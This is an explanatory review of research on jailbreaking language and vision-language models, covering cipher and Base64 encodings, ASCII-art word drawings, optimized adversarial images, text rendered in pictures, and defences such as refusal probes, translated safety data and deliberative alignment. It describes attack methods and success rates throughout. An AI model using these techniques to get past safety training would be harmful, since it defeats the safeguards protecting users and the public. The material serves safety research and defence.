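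Open models also varied in a later Base64 test. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* excluded Llama-3.1-8B because it could not decode the text. Two Qwen2.5 models could decode it. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, 20.9% of replies from the 14-billion-parameter version and 17.8% from the 32-billion-parameter version scored above 0.3, so the larger model was no more vulnerable.

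### A control without a cipher

CipherChat changed several things at once, so its main results don't isolate the effect of the cipher itself. SelfCipher, a second method from the same paper, can serve as a control because it kept the talk of a cipher and the harmful examples but left everything in plain language. Yuan and colleagues devised it for a different purpose, to bring out a "secret cipher" that they suspected language models have of their own. They also removed or replaced parts of the prompts one at a time. The table gives GPT-4's unsafe rates in percent for the English crime queries. A dash means the model produced hardly any valid replies.

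| What came with the query | Plain English | ASCII | Caesar | Morse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cipher instructions and harmful examples | 70.9 | 68.3 | 73.4 | 55.3 |
| Harmful examples only | 1.0 | 57.8 | 52.8 | 60.8 |
| Cipher instructions and harmless examples | 1.0 | 2.0 | 25.6 | 39.7 |
| Cipher instructions only | 3.0 | 6.5 | – | – |

The 70.9% in plain English is the most surprising number. GPT-4 could read those queries, and its refusal training covered English best, so an inability to recognise harmful requests in code cannot explain the failure. The instructions and the harmful examples had little effect separately but a large one together, which looks more like competing objectives, in which the model followed the pattern in the prompt at the expense of its training to refuse.

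Yuan and colleagues took the result as a sign that models have a secret cipher. They also suggested that telling a model to use something other than natural language takes it outside its safety training. When they replaced the cipher's name in the prompt with "English", the unsafe rate fell from 70.9% to 1.0%. This shows that mentioning a cipher mattered, but it is much weaker evidence for an internal cipher, since GPT-4 was reading and writing ordinary English throughout.

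The real codes also raised the unsafe rate on their own. When the prompt included harmful examples but no instructions about a cipher, the unsafe rate was 1.0% in plain English and between 52.8% and 60.8% in the three codes. Even when the examples were harmless, GPT-4 gave unsafe replies to a quarter of the queries in the Caesar cipher and two fifths of those in Morse code. Mismatched generalization would predict this, but it doesn't explain why ASCII was so much safer under the same conditions. Both failure modes that Wei and colleagues proposed probably contributed to the 72.1%.

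In the plain-language version, nearly all of both models' replies were readable, yet GPT-3.5 Turbo's unsafe rate was 38.2%, about half of GPT-4's. Decoding skill therefore cannot explain the difference. Yuan and colleagues attributed GPT-4's higher rates to its being better at understanding and following instructions, which would make it more responsive to harmful prompts as well as harmless ones.

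The researchers also invented ciphers that could not have appeared in any pretraining data. These failed even with more than ten examples in the prompt, so in 2023 far fewer ciphers worked than could be invented. That protection may not last, because Maskey and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which models learned arbitrary mappings from the prompt itself. There are too many such mappings for a developer to block them from a list.

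### Words drawn with characters

ASCII art is a picture made of typed characters, such as a large letter built from rows of asterisks. In *ArtPrompt*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024) first tested whether language models could read letters and digits drawn this way. One set contained 8,424 drawings of a single character in 234 fonts, and another 8,000 drawings of two to four characters.

GPT-4 did best but identified only 25.19% of the single characters and 3.26% of the sequences. Showing the models solved examples or asking them to reason step by step helped only slightly.

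The researchers then took 50 harmful requests from AdvBench and replaced a sensitive word in each with a drawing of that word. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the replies from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success. The table gives each model's accuracy on single characters and the attack's success rates against it, all in percent.

| Model | Characters recognised | Plain request | Drawn word, one font | Drawn word, any font |
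|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 13.50 | 0 | 72 | 78 |
| GPT-4 | 25.19 | 0 | 16 | 32 |
| Claude 2 | 11.16 | 0 | 20 | 52 |
| Gemini Pro | 13.00 | 6 | 60 | 76 |
| Llama-2-Chat 7B | 1.01 | 0 | 14 | 20 |

The average success rate was 36% when the researchers used only the most effective font and 52% when they allowed any font. As with low-resource languages, a model looks considerably weaker when the attacker has more options.

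The attack can work even though the model can hardly read the word drawn in ASCII art. Jiang and colleagues explain that the model can often infer the word from the rest of the sentence, while the drawing keeps the word from triggering a refusal. The inference probably fails sometimes. GPT-4 gave no recognisable refusal to 98% of the requests, but only 32% of its replies received the top harm score, so many of the others may have been vague or about the wrong thing.

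The ASCII art attack required a model to get only a rough idea of one word, whereas CipherChat required it to decode the whole conversation. Models that recognized the drawings better did not clearly give harmful answers more often. GPT-4 read the drawings best and had the second-lowest attack success rate, while Llama-2-Chat read almost none and had the lowest. The five models also differed in their safety training, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of recognition.

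Jiang and colleagues also trained GPT-3.5 on ASCII drawings of single characters, which raised its accuracy at recognizing them from 10.26% to 71.54%. With the most effective font, the share of replies with the top harm score then fell from 72% to 64%. The researchers took this as a sign that training on such material could reduce the vulnerability. The drop was only four requests out of 50, so the evidence is weak, but it does count against the idea that a model always becomes less safe as it learns to read an unusual format.

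Filters that search for forbidden words miss a word drawn in ASCII art because the drawing is made of symbols and spaces that form letters only when viewed across several rows. These filters process text one character at a time, row by row, so they find no string that matches their list.

Jiang and colleagues tested three other defences:

- A filter that blocks improbable text lowered the average success rate only from 52% to 50%.
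- Splitting the input into smaller fragments left the average at 52% and raised GPT-4's rate from 32% to 56%. The researchers suspect that the added spaces acted as a new font.
- Having a model paraphrase the request first lowered the average to 39%, and Claude 2's rate from 52% to 8%, probably because paraphrasing broke up the drawing.

None of these was a classifier trained to recognise harmful content. A classifier that screened the model's replies might still have caught harmful answers, because the drawing hid only part of the request and the replies were in ordinary English. CipherChat is harder to catch this way because the replies are encoded too.

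### Why Base64 stopped working on GPT-4

By the autumn of 2023, Base64 encoding had almost stopped working as an attack on GPT-4. Yong and colleagues compared it with translation and found that it succeeded on only one of 520 requests (0.19%), while five succeeded in plain English. That spring, Wei and colleagues had measured a 34% success rate on an earlier version of the model.

Yong and colleagues guessed that OpenAI had added safeguards against the known attacks. OpenAI knew about this one, because Wei and colleagues had sent it their preliminary results before publishing and received an acknowledgement.

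The two tests used different requests, however, and every method they shared succeeded less often in the later one. The popular role-play prompt fell from 75% to 56%, the prompt forbidding ordinary refusals from 25% to 12%, and a third method from 22% to 2.5%. Some of the drop in Base64 could therefore come from blunter requests or a generally more cautious model. But Base64 fell to less than a hundredth of its earlier rate, a much larger proportional drop than any other method's, so a specific countermeasure against it is plausible.

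It is less clear how the countermeasure worked. Yong and colleagues recorded refusals for 99.62% of the Base64 requests, but they also counted replies in which the model claimed not to understand the language. GPT-4 may have decoded the requests and recognised that they were harmful, a skill that could carry over to other codes. Or it may have learned to refuse anything in Base64, which would not stop harmful requests in Morse code.

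Later tests of encoded requests can be just as ambiguous. *SORRY-Bench* (2024), a benchmark of refusals, adopted four of the encodings used by Yuan and colleagues. It decodes every reply before judging it. As *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) points out, this turns a reply that is not in the expected cipher into noise, which the judge counts as a failure to comply. A model that answered a harmful request in plain English could therefore be scored as safe. Souly and colleagues told their human graders to penalise unreadable Base64 replies heavily. That is reasonable for measuring whether an answer would help anyone, but a low score given for this reason is not evidence that the model refused.

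OpenAI had more likely dealt with one format, or a few, than given GPT-4 a general fix. The best evidence comes from Yuan and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues, who tested other formats on the same June 2023 version. CipherChat's 72.1% depended on harmful examples, which the Base64 test did not include, so its results with harmless examples are a fairer comparison. With those examples, GPT-4 still had unsafe rates of 25.6% in the Caesar cipher and 39.7% in Morse code. ArtPrompt used requests from the same collection as Yong and colleagues and succeeded on 16% of them with a single font. The prompts and judges differed, so the exact numbers are not comparable, but a general fix should have kept all of these rates much closer to the 0.19% for Base64.

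*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) argues that safety training tends to overfit to the patterns it contains, which would explain such narrow repairs. *Exposing LLM Safety Gaps Through Mathematical Encoding* (2026) shows a similar contrast. Attacks on Claude succeeded at most 3.1% of the time with simple rule-based encodings, but up to 57.2% of the time with more elaborate rewritings.

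## Harmful requests carried by images

ArtPrompt's drawings reached the model as rows of typed characters, which it could hardly read as shapes. Vision-language models take in pictures, and many can easily read words printed in them. In 2023, several research groups found that an image could get these models to produce harmful answers that they would have refused to give if prompted with text alone.

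The groups did this in three ways. Some used a computer search to alter an image until it disrupted the model's behaviour, and kept the harmful request in ordinary text. Some wrote the request, or the harmful part of it, in the image. Others used an ordinary picture, such as one of a weapon, to supply a meaning that the text left out.

Only the altered images are a problem of adversarial robustness in the strict sense, which is how well a system withstands inputs computed to make it fail. Written words and ordinary pictures exploit coverage gaps. Fewer people can attack with altered images, because computing one normally requires a copy of the model, whereas anyone can put words in a picture.

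### How an image reaches the language model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It looks each token up in a table and replaces it with a long list of numbers, called an embedding. All later steps use the embeddings.

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, describe how developers of open models added images to this design. A vision encoder, which is a separate network already trained on pictures, turns the image into numbers that describe its content. A projection then converts those numbers into embeddings of the kind the language model uses for text. For an image $I$ and a text of $n$ tokens, the language model receives the sequence

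$$\big(P(V(I)),\; E(t_1),\; E(t_2),\; \dots,\; E(t_n)\big)$$

where $V$ is the vision encoder, $P$ the projection, $E$ the lookup table and $t_1$ to $t_n$ the tokens. The image usually fills several places in the sequence. In MiniGPT-4, an open model unrelated to OpenAI's GPT-4 despite its name, it fills 32. OpenAI had not disclosed how GPT-4 handles images, so this account applies to the open models.

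Developers of open vision-language models usually started with a language model that had already learned to refuse some requests. MiniGPT-4's developers left the language model unchanged and trained only the projection, the part that connects it to the vision encoder. LLaVA's developers trained the projection and the language model together. Both teams used captioned pictures and instructions about pictures, which teach the projection to make a photograph of a dog affect the language model in roughly the same way as the word "dog", but contain little or nothing about which requests to refuse.

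Refusal training on text uses only embeddings from the lookup table. The projection can produce embeddings that match no entry in the table, so a harmful request may arrive in a form that no refusal example had. Similarly, the detective publisher's assistant might answer a photographed note asking who the murderer was, because it could read the note but had learned to refuse only typed questions.

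Gong, Ran and colleagues (2023), in *FigStep*, plotted models' internal representations of 50 forbidden and 50 harmless questions on each of three topics. In LLaVA and one version of MiniGPT-4, typed questions formed separate forbidden and harmless groups, but the groups overlapped when the questions were shown as pictures of text. This supports the idea that the models distinguished harmful from harmless requests less well in images. However, the plots compress thousands of dimensions into two, which can hide a real separation, and a third model, CogVLM, showed no separation even for typed questions.

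### Images altered by optimization

Researchers had known for about a decade that small computed changes to a photograph could make an image classifier mislabel it. They call such inputs adversarial examples. The standard method uses the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, to calculate how a tiny change in each pixel would affect the output. It then repeatedly adjusts the pixels in the direction that helps the attacker.

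Carlini and colleagues applied the method to LLaVA, LLaMA Adapter and two versions of MiniGPT-4, all open systems. They tried to make each model produce a chosen toxic phrase in reply to a harmless conversation, and succeeded in every case. Text-only attacks on Vicuna, the language model inside MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA, succeeded at most 8% of the time.

The comparison makes typed input look safer than it was. To test whether the text attacks were too weak, Carlini and colleagues built test cases on GPT-2, an older model, where they knew a working input existed. The better of the two attacks found one in only 11% of cases, and in 31% when it could use ten times as many tokens. They concluded that this attack's failure against Vicuna was poor evidence of robustness, and conjectured that a stronger text attack would succeed.

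Making a model swear is also very different from getting useful help with a crime. The researchers chose toxic phrases because a program can check for them. They did get one model to advise on getting away with murder, but they called the advice rather poor and attributed this to the model's limited ability.

Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, showed that a single altered image could weaken a model's refusals of many different requests. They optimized the image to make the model more likely to produce 66 derogatory sentences about one gender, one race and humanity in general. They then paired it with 40 harmful plain-text instructions and checked ten replies to each by hand. The table gives the attack success rates for MiniGPT-4 in percent. For the "slightly altered" column, they changed each colour value of a panda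 photograph by at most 16 steps out of 255, while the "unrestricted" image could look like anything.

| Type of instruction | Harmless image | Slightly altered image | Unrestricted image | Optimized text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on identity groups | 26.2 | 61.5 | 78.5 | 58.5 |
| Disinformation | 48.9 | 58.9 | 91.1 | 68.9 |
| Violence and crime | 50.1 | 80.0 | 84.0 | 24.0 |
| Hostility to humanity | 20.0 | 50.0 | 63.3 | 26.7 |

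The altered images raised the rates for disinformation and violent crime even though none of the 66 sentences gave instructions for either, so the images did more than make the model repeat those sentences. But MiniGPT-4 was an easy target, since it already followed about half of the instructions in both categories when given a harmless image.

A version of LLaVA built on Llama-2-Chat was a harder test for the attack because Meta had given Llama-2-Chat more thorough safety training. Qi and colleagues gave this version 1,225 text openings that tend to draw toxic continuations. It produced toxic text for 9.2% of them without an attack and for 52.3% with an image optimized against it. The rates for MiniGPT-4 were 34.8% and 67.2%. Llama-2-Chat's safety training lowered both rates, but the attack still raised the toxic rate by more than 40 percentage points.

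Images are easier to optimize than text because pixel values can change by small steps, each of which has a small and predictable effect. Text can only change by whole tokens. Images also offer far more possibilities. By Qi and colleagues' count, an image of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel and 256 levels for each, can take

$$256^{3 \times 224 \times 224} \approx 10^{362{,}507}$$

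different forms. In MiniGPT-4 it occupies the space of 32 text tokens, and a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows only $10^{128}$ texts of that length. The text attack in the table took about 12 times as much computation as the image attack and was usually less effective. Qi and colleagues cautioned that better search methods for text might narrow the difference.

In all of these tests, refusal training already covered the typed request, which was in plain English. The image added no meaning that a developer could have missed, and it could look like noise. More refusal examples or a filter for image content would therefore not obviously solve the problem.

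### Altered images rarely work on other models

The attacks described so far required the target model's weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their main models secret, so an outsider would have to compute an image on an open model and hope it transferred, meaning it also worked on the closed one. There was reason to expect transfer, because adversarial images often transfer between image classifiers, and in 2023 researchers computed strings of text on open models that also jailbroke GPT-4, Claude 2 and Google's Bard.

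Qi and colleagues had found that images optimized on one of their three models had some effect on the other two. The image they optimized on MiniGPT-4 raised the share of toxic continuations from 34.2% to 57.5% in InstructBLIP, which uses the same language model, and from 9.2% to 17.9% in the Llama-2 version of LLaVA. For each pair of models, they reported the most successful of four images.

In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024), Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues tested transfer on a much larger scale, with more than 40 open models. They optimized images to make a model give harmful answers that were useful to the person asking, and had Claude 3 Opus score the results. An image optimized against one model always jailbroke that model but hardly affected any other. It made no difference whether the two models shared a vision encoder or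 a language model, or whether the language model had received safety training.

For each of three groups of eight models, the researchers optimized one image against all eight at once. Each image jailbroke every model in its group, including on requests that the researchers had not used to compute it, but still did not jailbreak any model outside the group. Attacking eight models took about as many steps as attacking one. Safety training did not noticeably slow the optimization, which is further evidence that refusal training offers little protection against someone who has the weights.

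The researchers then tested transfer under conditions that should make it easiest. They optimized an image against one of four models that had started out identical and received overlapping training data. That model's score for harmful and useful answers reached about 87.5%, while the other three models' scores rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. Transfer also weakened as a model continued training. An image optimized on an early version produced a score of only about 40% on a later version of the same model, compared with roughly 30% without the attack.

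Strong transfer required attacking a group of near-copies of the target. Schaeffer and colleagues brought the target's score close to the maximum by attacking eight models that each differed from it in one detail of training. Even this failed when the target was trained in two stages instead of one, although it had started from the same components.

These results conflict less with those of Qi and colleagues than they may seem to. Qi and colleagues counted toxic continuations of texts that already invited them, an easier goal than getting useful answers to harmful requests. Toxicity rose most when they transferred images between the two models built on Vicuna, and they kept the best image for each pair of models. Schaeffer and colleagues describe the earlier result as increased toxicity without full transfer of a jailbreak.

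The negative result is good news for closed models. An outsider does not normally have eight near-copies of a company's model, so the 100% success rate reported by Carlini and colleagues is weak evidence of the risk that altered images pose to such a model. However, Schaeffer and colleagues tested only open models and did not claim that transfer was impossible. *Text-Anchored Semantic Perturbations for Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports some transfer to closed models, as measured by an automatic judge. A company that offers a lightly modified version of a public model may also be more exposed, since an attacker can download the original.

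The result does not protect open models, whose weights are available to anyone. It also does not apply to images that carry a readable harmful request, because those require no optimization and can work on any model that understands them.

### Harmful text shown as a picture

Gong and colleagues turned harmful requests into plain pictures of text and paired each with harmless typed wording that told the model to respond to the picture. They needed no access to a model's weights, only the ability to send it input and read the reply. Their test set contained 500 questions that GPT-4 had written on ten topics forbidden by OpenAI's or Meta's usage policies. The researchers checked the questions and judged all replies by hand. They made five attempts per question and counted a success if any of them produced a forbidden answer. These are the success rates in percent for six open models:

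| Model | Typed question | Picture of text |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, 7B | 57.4 | 84.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13B | 45.4 | 88.2 |
| MiniGPT-4 with Llama-2-Chat, 7B | 23.8 | 82.6 |
| MiniGPT-4 with Vicuna, 7B | 50.6 | 68.0 |
| MiniGPT-4 with Vicuna, 13B | 83.4 | 85.2 |
| CogVLM | 8.2 | 87.0 |
| Average | 44.8 | 82.5 |

Part of the increase in the average comes from CogVLM, which tended to misunderstand typed questions rather than refuse them. It often replied that the image contained no such information, although it had received no image. Without CogVLM, the averages are 52.1% and 81.6%. MiniGPT-4 with the larger Vicuna model already refused few typed questions.

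The clearest case is MiniGPT-4 with Llama-2-Chat, because it refused typed questions on most topics. On seven of the ten topics, including illegal activity, hate speech and malware, the attack success rate rose from 5.1% with typed questions to 76.9% with images. On the other three, legal, financial and health advice, the model already gave forbidden answers to 67.3% of typed questions. That rate reflects the strictness of the policies more than any danger in the answers.

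The pictures came with new wording, so Gong and colleagues also checked how much of the effect came from the wording alone. On a subset of 50 questions, they sent the same words either entirely as text or divided between picture and text. The attack succeeded against LLaVA 60% of the time with text alone and 92% with the picture. The rates were 30% and 90% for MiniGPT-4, and 0% and 82% for CogVLM. The new wording alone had increased LLaVA's rate from 32% for the original typed question to 60%, but moving the harmful part into the picture raised the rate much further in all three models.

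A picture alone was not enough. When the researchers put the original question in the picture and asked the model to answer it, the attack succeeded 0% of the time against LLaVA, 26% against MiniGPT-4 and 4% against CogVLM. As with CipherChat, mismatched generalization and competing objectives probably both contributed.

Counting the best of five attempts inflated the results less than it did for some other attacks. With a single attempt, the success rate was 82% on LLaVA and up to 60% on the other two models. Human reviewers put the attack's success rate at 82% to 92% and an automatic judge put it at 64% to 72%, but the gap between pictures and typed questions was equally clear under both.

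Gong and colleagues compared their pictures with translation and CipherChat on 150 questions that MiniGPT-4 with Llama-2-Chat always refused when they were typed. Pictures succeeded on 69% of them, translation on 3% and CipherChat on 2%. The researchers attributed the two low rates to Llama-2's strict safety training on text, but a model this small may have been unable to read many of the ciphers and translations.

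Tests with random noise suggest that these pictures differ from optimized images. Gong and colleagues added enough noise to degrade the pictures visibly, but the success rate fell only from 90% to 86% for MiniGPT-4 and from 82% to 76% for CogVLM, and stayed at 92% for LLaVA. Qi and colleagues added noise to their optimized images and then used an image generator to remove it. For the most effective image, the share of toxic replies fell from 67.2% to between 30% and 39%, about the level without an attack, although the treatment worked less well on one of the more subtle images. The two treatments were not identical, but the difference in results makes sense because an optimized image depends on a precise pattern of pixel values, while a printed sentence works as long as the model can read it.

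The attack also worked on closed models, though less often. On the 50-question subset, the success rate for GPT-4V, OpenAI's 2023 vision-language model, rose from 18% to 34%, with ten attempts per question for the pictures. For the newer GPT-4o, it rose from 28% to 48%. Gong and colleagues attributed GPT-4V's lower rate to a tool that OpenAI used to detect harmful text in images. A variant designed to evade the tool raised the rates to 70% for GPT-4V and 62% for GPT-4o. If they are right, the tool had been compensating for a gap in the model's own refusal training. Fifty questions are too few to compare the two models closely, but keeping the weights secret did not prevent this kind of attack. The researchers reported their findings to OpenAI and the developers of the open models before submitting the paper.

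### Ordinary pictures that supply the harmful meaning

A picture can also make a harmless-looking question harmful without containing any words. The text might ask how to make "this product" while the picture shows a bomb. In *MM-SafetyBench*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) tested this with 1,680 questions in 13 categories. They replaced the key phrase in each question with a reference to the image and prepared three images: one made by an image generator, one with the phrase written out, and one combining the two. They gave the 5,040 resulting text-image pairs to 12 open models, again without using the models' weights, and had GPT-4 judge the replies.

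Attacks on the smaller LLaVA-1.5 model succeeded 41.0% of the time on average with text alone and 72.1% with the combined image. Most of that increase came from the written phrase, which reached 71.5% on its own, compared with 45.4% for the generated picture alone. For the larger LLaVA-1.5 model, the generated picture added 0.6 percentage points.

Five of the 13 categories blur these averages. They cover political lobbying, government decisions, and legal, financial and health advice, and both LLaVA models already failed on at least 79% of the typed questions in each. In the advice categories, a reply counted as unsafe if it lacked a disclaimer. The remaining eight categories cover more obvious harms such as fraud, malware and hate speech. Averaging the published rates for those eight gives the following success rates in percent:

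| Model | Text only | Generated picture | Written phrase | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, 7B | 11.4 | 16.1 | 55.2 | 55.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13B | 15.6 | 16.1 | 56.1 | 57.0 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.7 | 6.5 | 17.3 | 17.9 |

Written words in an image were clearly effective against all three models, which supports the FigStep results with a different set of questions. The evidence for ordinary pictures is much weaker, because they raised the attack success rate only slightly on average and lowered it for malware requests to both LLaVA models. An image generator can hardly draw malware recognisably, and a model that can't tell what a picture shows will probably give an irrelevant answer. The average increase may therefore be small because pictures weaken refusals but also make some requests harder to understand.

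A preliminary experiment by Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by writing out 300 harmful questions in full and pairing each with either a related or an unrelated photograph. With unrelated photographs, LLaVA-1.5 gave harmful answers to about 5% of the questions on illegal activity and 2% of those on hate speech. Related photographs raised these rates substantially, although the model did not need them to understand the questions. The researchers' explanation is that a related photograph makes the model rely more on its image training, which they say contained no safety examples. They did not test this directly.

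Some attack success rates in the main test were low because the models misunderstood the requests. IDEFICS, one of the 12 models, appeared safe mainly because it produced irrelevant text. Liu and colleagues therefore measured refusals separately and found no model that both refused reliably and understood what it was refusing.

They also tried adding a short reminder to refuse harmful questions. For the smaller LLaVA-1.5 model, this lowered the success rate with the combined images from 72.1% to 17.1%. The model could evidently recognise many of these requests as harmful when told to check, as one would expect from a coverage gap. The test did not include harmless requests, so the reminder may also have caused over-refusal that went unmeasured. Gong and colleagues had less success with a similar reminder against FigStep. The reminder lowered the attack's success rate from 82% to 64% for CogVLM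 and from 90% to 80% for MiniGPT-4, but had no effect on the larger LLaVA-1.5 model.

Liu and colleagues did not test closed models and warned that their images might work less well on systems such as GPT-4 or Gemini. Developers have since added safeguards for images, but Shi, Lyu and colleagues (2026) report in *MME-Safety* that combinations of text and images still easily get past protections designed for only one of the two.

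## How safety training and filters can be extended

Extending refusal training should help more when a model recognises a harmful request but answers it anyway than when it doesn't recognise the harm. LLaVA-1.5 seemed to recognise many of the harmful requests in images, since a short reminder stopped most of the attacks. For languages, researchers have begun to look inside models for signs of whether they recognise harmful requests.

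### Recognising harm and refusing it

In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) studied three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama-3.1, Qwen2.5 and Aya Expanse, which Cohere built for multilingual use. They took 385 harmful requests from AdvBench and made a harmless version of each by replacing the harmful phrase while keeping the sentence's length and structure. They machine-translated both versions into 17 languages and sorted all 18 languages, including English, into four tiers by the amount of training data available.

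Each layer of a language model represents the text being processed as a long list of numbers, called activations. Ifebi and colleagues recorded the activations at the end of each prompt, just before the model would begin its reply, and used them to measure two things.

The first question was whether the activations contained information about harm. For each language, the researchers trained a probe, a very simple classifier, to separate the harmful requests from their harmless counterparts using only the activations. They scored it by the probability that it rates a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

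The second was how strongly the activations pointed towards a refusal. Earlier research had found that models refuse largely along one direction in the space of activations: removing this direction suppresses refusals, and adding it makes a model refuse harmless requests. Ifebi and colleagues estimated the direction from English prompts as

$$\hat{r} = \frac{\bar{h}_R - \bar{h}_C}{\lVert \bar{h}_R - \bar{h}_C \rVert}$$

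where $\bar{h}_R$ is the average activation for requests the model refused and $\bar{h}_C$ the average for those it answered. They assumed that a model refuses a request with activation $h$ when $\hat{r} \cdot h$ exceeds a threshold. If the probe scores badly in a language, the model has probably not recognised the harm. If the probe scores well but the activations stay below the threshold, the model has the information and doesn't act on it.

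When harmful requests were only translated, Llama failed to refuse about 8% of them in the highest tier and more than 70% in the two lowest. The probes scored at least 0.85 in the top three tiers, which include Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi and Swahili. In these languages, the information about harm was present but often did not produce a refusal. In Yoruba and Zulu, which are in the lowest tier, the probes performed close to chance in the later layers. The researchers found no case in which a model's signal of harm was strong enough to trigger a refusal but something else suppressed it.

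If this is right, refusal examples should work for Turkish and Hindi, but models first need to understand Yoruba and Zulu better. The tiers are only a rough guide, however. Qwen failed to refuse 96% of the requests in Swahili and 75% in Yoruba, even though Swahili is in a higher tier.

The failure rates probably overstate the danger. After removing replies that were very short or in the wrong language, Ifebi and colleagues counted a reply as a successful attack unless a classifier labelled it a refusal. A fluent reply that misread the question therefore counted as a success. Llama's 100% in Yoruba is not comparable with GPT-4's 53% in Zulu, for which annotators counted only replies with harmful content.

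A probe could also score well by detecting individual words, even if the model had no general representation of harm, because the twins differ in vocabulary (one pair replaces inciting violence with encouraging peace). The researchers also found that the activation patterns separating harmful from harmless requests in the lowest tier were nearly at right angles to the English ones. They think this is why harmful requests in these languages don't trigger refusals. But in a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any two unrelated directions are nearly at right angles, so the result may only confirm that the probes found little to detect.

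Ifebi and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. They did not alter the activations to see whether refusals returned, and they tested no large models. They also found that changing how a request was written, without changing its meaning, produced different patterns of failure, so a fix for plain translations may not work for other variants.

### Translated safety examples

The most direct fix is to translate refusal training into the languages it missed. Deng and colleagues, who built the MultiJail test, called their version Self-Defence. A language model expands a small set of English examples into a larger set of harmful requests paired with refusals and ordinary requests paired with helpful answers. The model then translates these into the target languages, so nobody has to write examples in Bengali or Javanese by hand. Finally, the developer fine-tunes the model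 on the combined set.

Self-Defence lowered ChatGPT's rate of unsafe responses, both to requests sent on their own and to those combined with a role-play prompt. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter, 2025) cites Self-Defence as evidence that fine-tuning works against failures in low-resource languages. However, raising the share of safety examples made the model less useful for general tasks.

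*The Language Barrier* reported a much less encouraging result with an open model, the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which had no prior safety training. The researchers translated a safety dataset released by Anthropic and trained the model on it in five high-resource languages, including English and Chinese, and five low-resource ones, including Hausa, Igbo and Urdu. They trained one version only to imitate good answers, and trained another further through reinforcement learning with a multilingual reward model. For comparison, they tested the chat version of Llama 2, which Meta had trained.

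The table gives two percentages for each group of languages. The harmful rate is the share of harmful answers among replies that were either harmful or refusals, and the relevance rate is the share of all replies that addressed the request.

| Version of Llama 2 | Harmful, high-resource | Harmful, low-resource | Relevant, high-resource | Relevant, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 77.4 | 80.4 | 33.0 | 24.8 |
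| Imitation of translated examples | 57.4 | 70.6 | 37.8 | 28.2 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 66.0 | 78.0 | 33.8 | 23.6 |
| Meta's chat version | 35.6 | 57.0 | 90.8 | 36.8 |

Training by imitation lowered the rate of harmful responses by 20 percentage points in high-resource languages and by about 10 in low-resource ones. After reinforcement learning was added, the total improvement in low-resource languages was only 2.4 points. Training on a single low-resource language did not help, even in that language.

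The researchers attribute the gap to pretraining, mainly by elimination. Before safety training, the two groups differed by only 3 points, so the model was not markedly more harmful in low-resource languages. The gap opened during safety training, but the model saw the same material in every language, so an imbalance in the safety examples can't explain it. The remaining explanation is that pretraining taught the model too little of these languages for it to learn from the examples.

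The reward model's results support this explanation. The model picked the better of two replies 63.3% of the time in high-resource languages but 49.4% in low-resource ones, no better than chance. Its scores therefore gave reinforcement learning in Hausa or Igbo almost no information about which replies were better.

A direct test of the explanation gave weaker support. The researchers repeated the imitation training on ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with additional multilingual pretraining. Its harmful rate in low-resource languages was 68.2%, compared with 70.6% for the original. But the rate in high-resource languages also fell, from 57.4% to 55.0%, so the gap stayed at 13.2 points. More pretraining may have made the model slightly safer overall, but it didn't help low-resource languages more than high-resource ones.

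Translation errors could also explain part of the result. The same small translation system produced the training examples, the test requests and the English versions of the replies. If its Igbo was poor, the model was learning from garbled refusals, and a better balance between languages would not have helped. The rates of harmful replies for low-resource languages are also based on less than 40% of the replies, because the others were irrelevant.

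Later work narrows the conclusion without overturning it. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) tested the much larger Llama-3.3-70B on MultiJail requests. Its unsafe rate was 7.9% in English and 8.9% in Thai, but between 12.7% and 16.2% in Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic and Korean. Of these five non-English languages, Meta officially supported only Thai. Less text is available in Thai than in Chinese, so the amount of pretraining data cannot fully explain the differences. A developer's work on a particular language also seems to matter.

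The probe results in *Minionese* fit the pretraining account for Yoruba and Zulu, but not for languages such as Hindi. Self-Defence's success on ChatGPT is consistent with that account, because ChatGPT already gave relevant answers in most of the languages Deng and colleagues used. Translated safety data is therefore a good fix for languages a model already handles well, but it is unproven for those the model can barely handle.

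### Reasoning over a written policy

Developers who translate examples must still anticipate each language and code. In *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), OpenAI instead trained models to reason about a written safety policy before answering. The method applies to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before their final reply.

OpenAI first gave a model harmful and harmless prompts together with the relevant policy text, and had it write out its reasoning and an answer. A second model, which also had the policy, graded the results and discarded the poor ones. OpenAI then fine-tuned the model on the remaining examples with the policy text removed from the prompts, so the model had to learn to recall the policy without being shown it. Finally, OpenAI trained the model with reinforcement learning, using the grading model to reward answers that complied with the policy.

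To test generalization, OpenAI trained one version of a model on safety data that contained only English and no encoded text, then tested it on jailbreaks in other languages and in encodings. It did about as well as a version trained on the full range of safety data. If mismatched generalization meant that every kind of input needed its own refusal examples, the English-only version should have done worse.

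A plausible explanation is that reasoning lets the model work out what an unfamiliar input, such as a Base64 prompt, asks for and then apply the policy to the plain request. Its ability to read the code then helps it refuse, whereas in earlier models that ability only helped it answer. This works only if the model understands the input, so it helps little in a language in which the model cannot recognise harm. OpenAI ran the test on its own models with its own data, and outsiders cannot repeat it.

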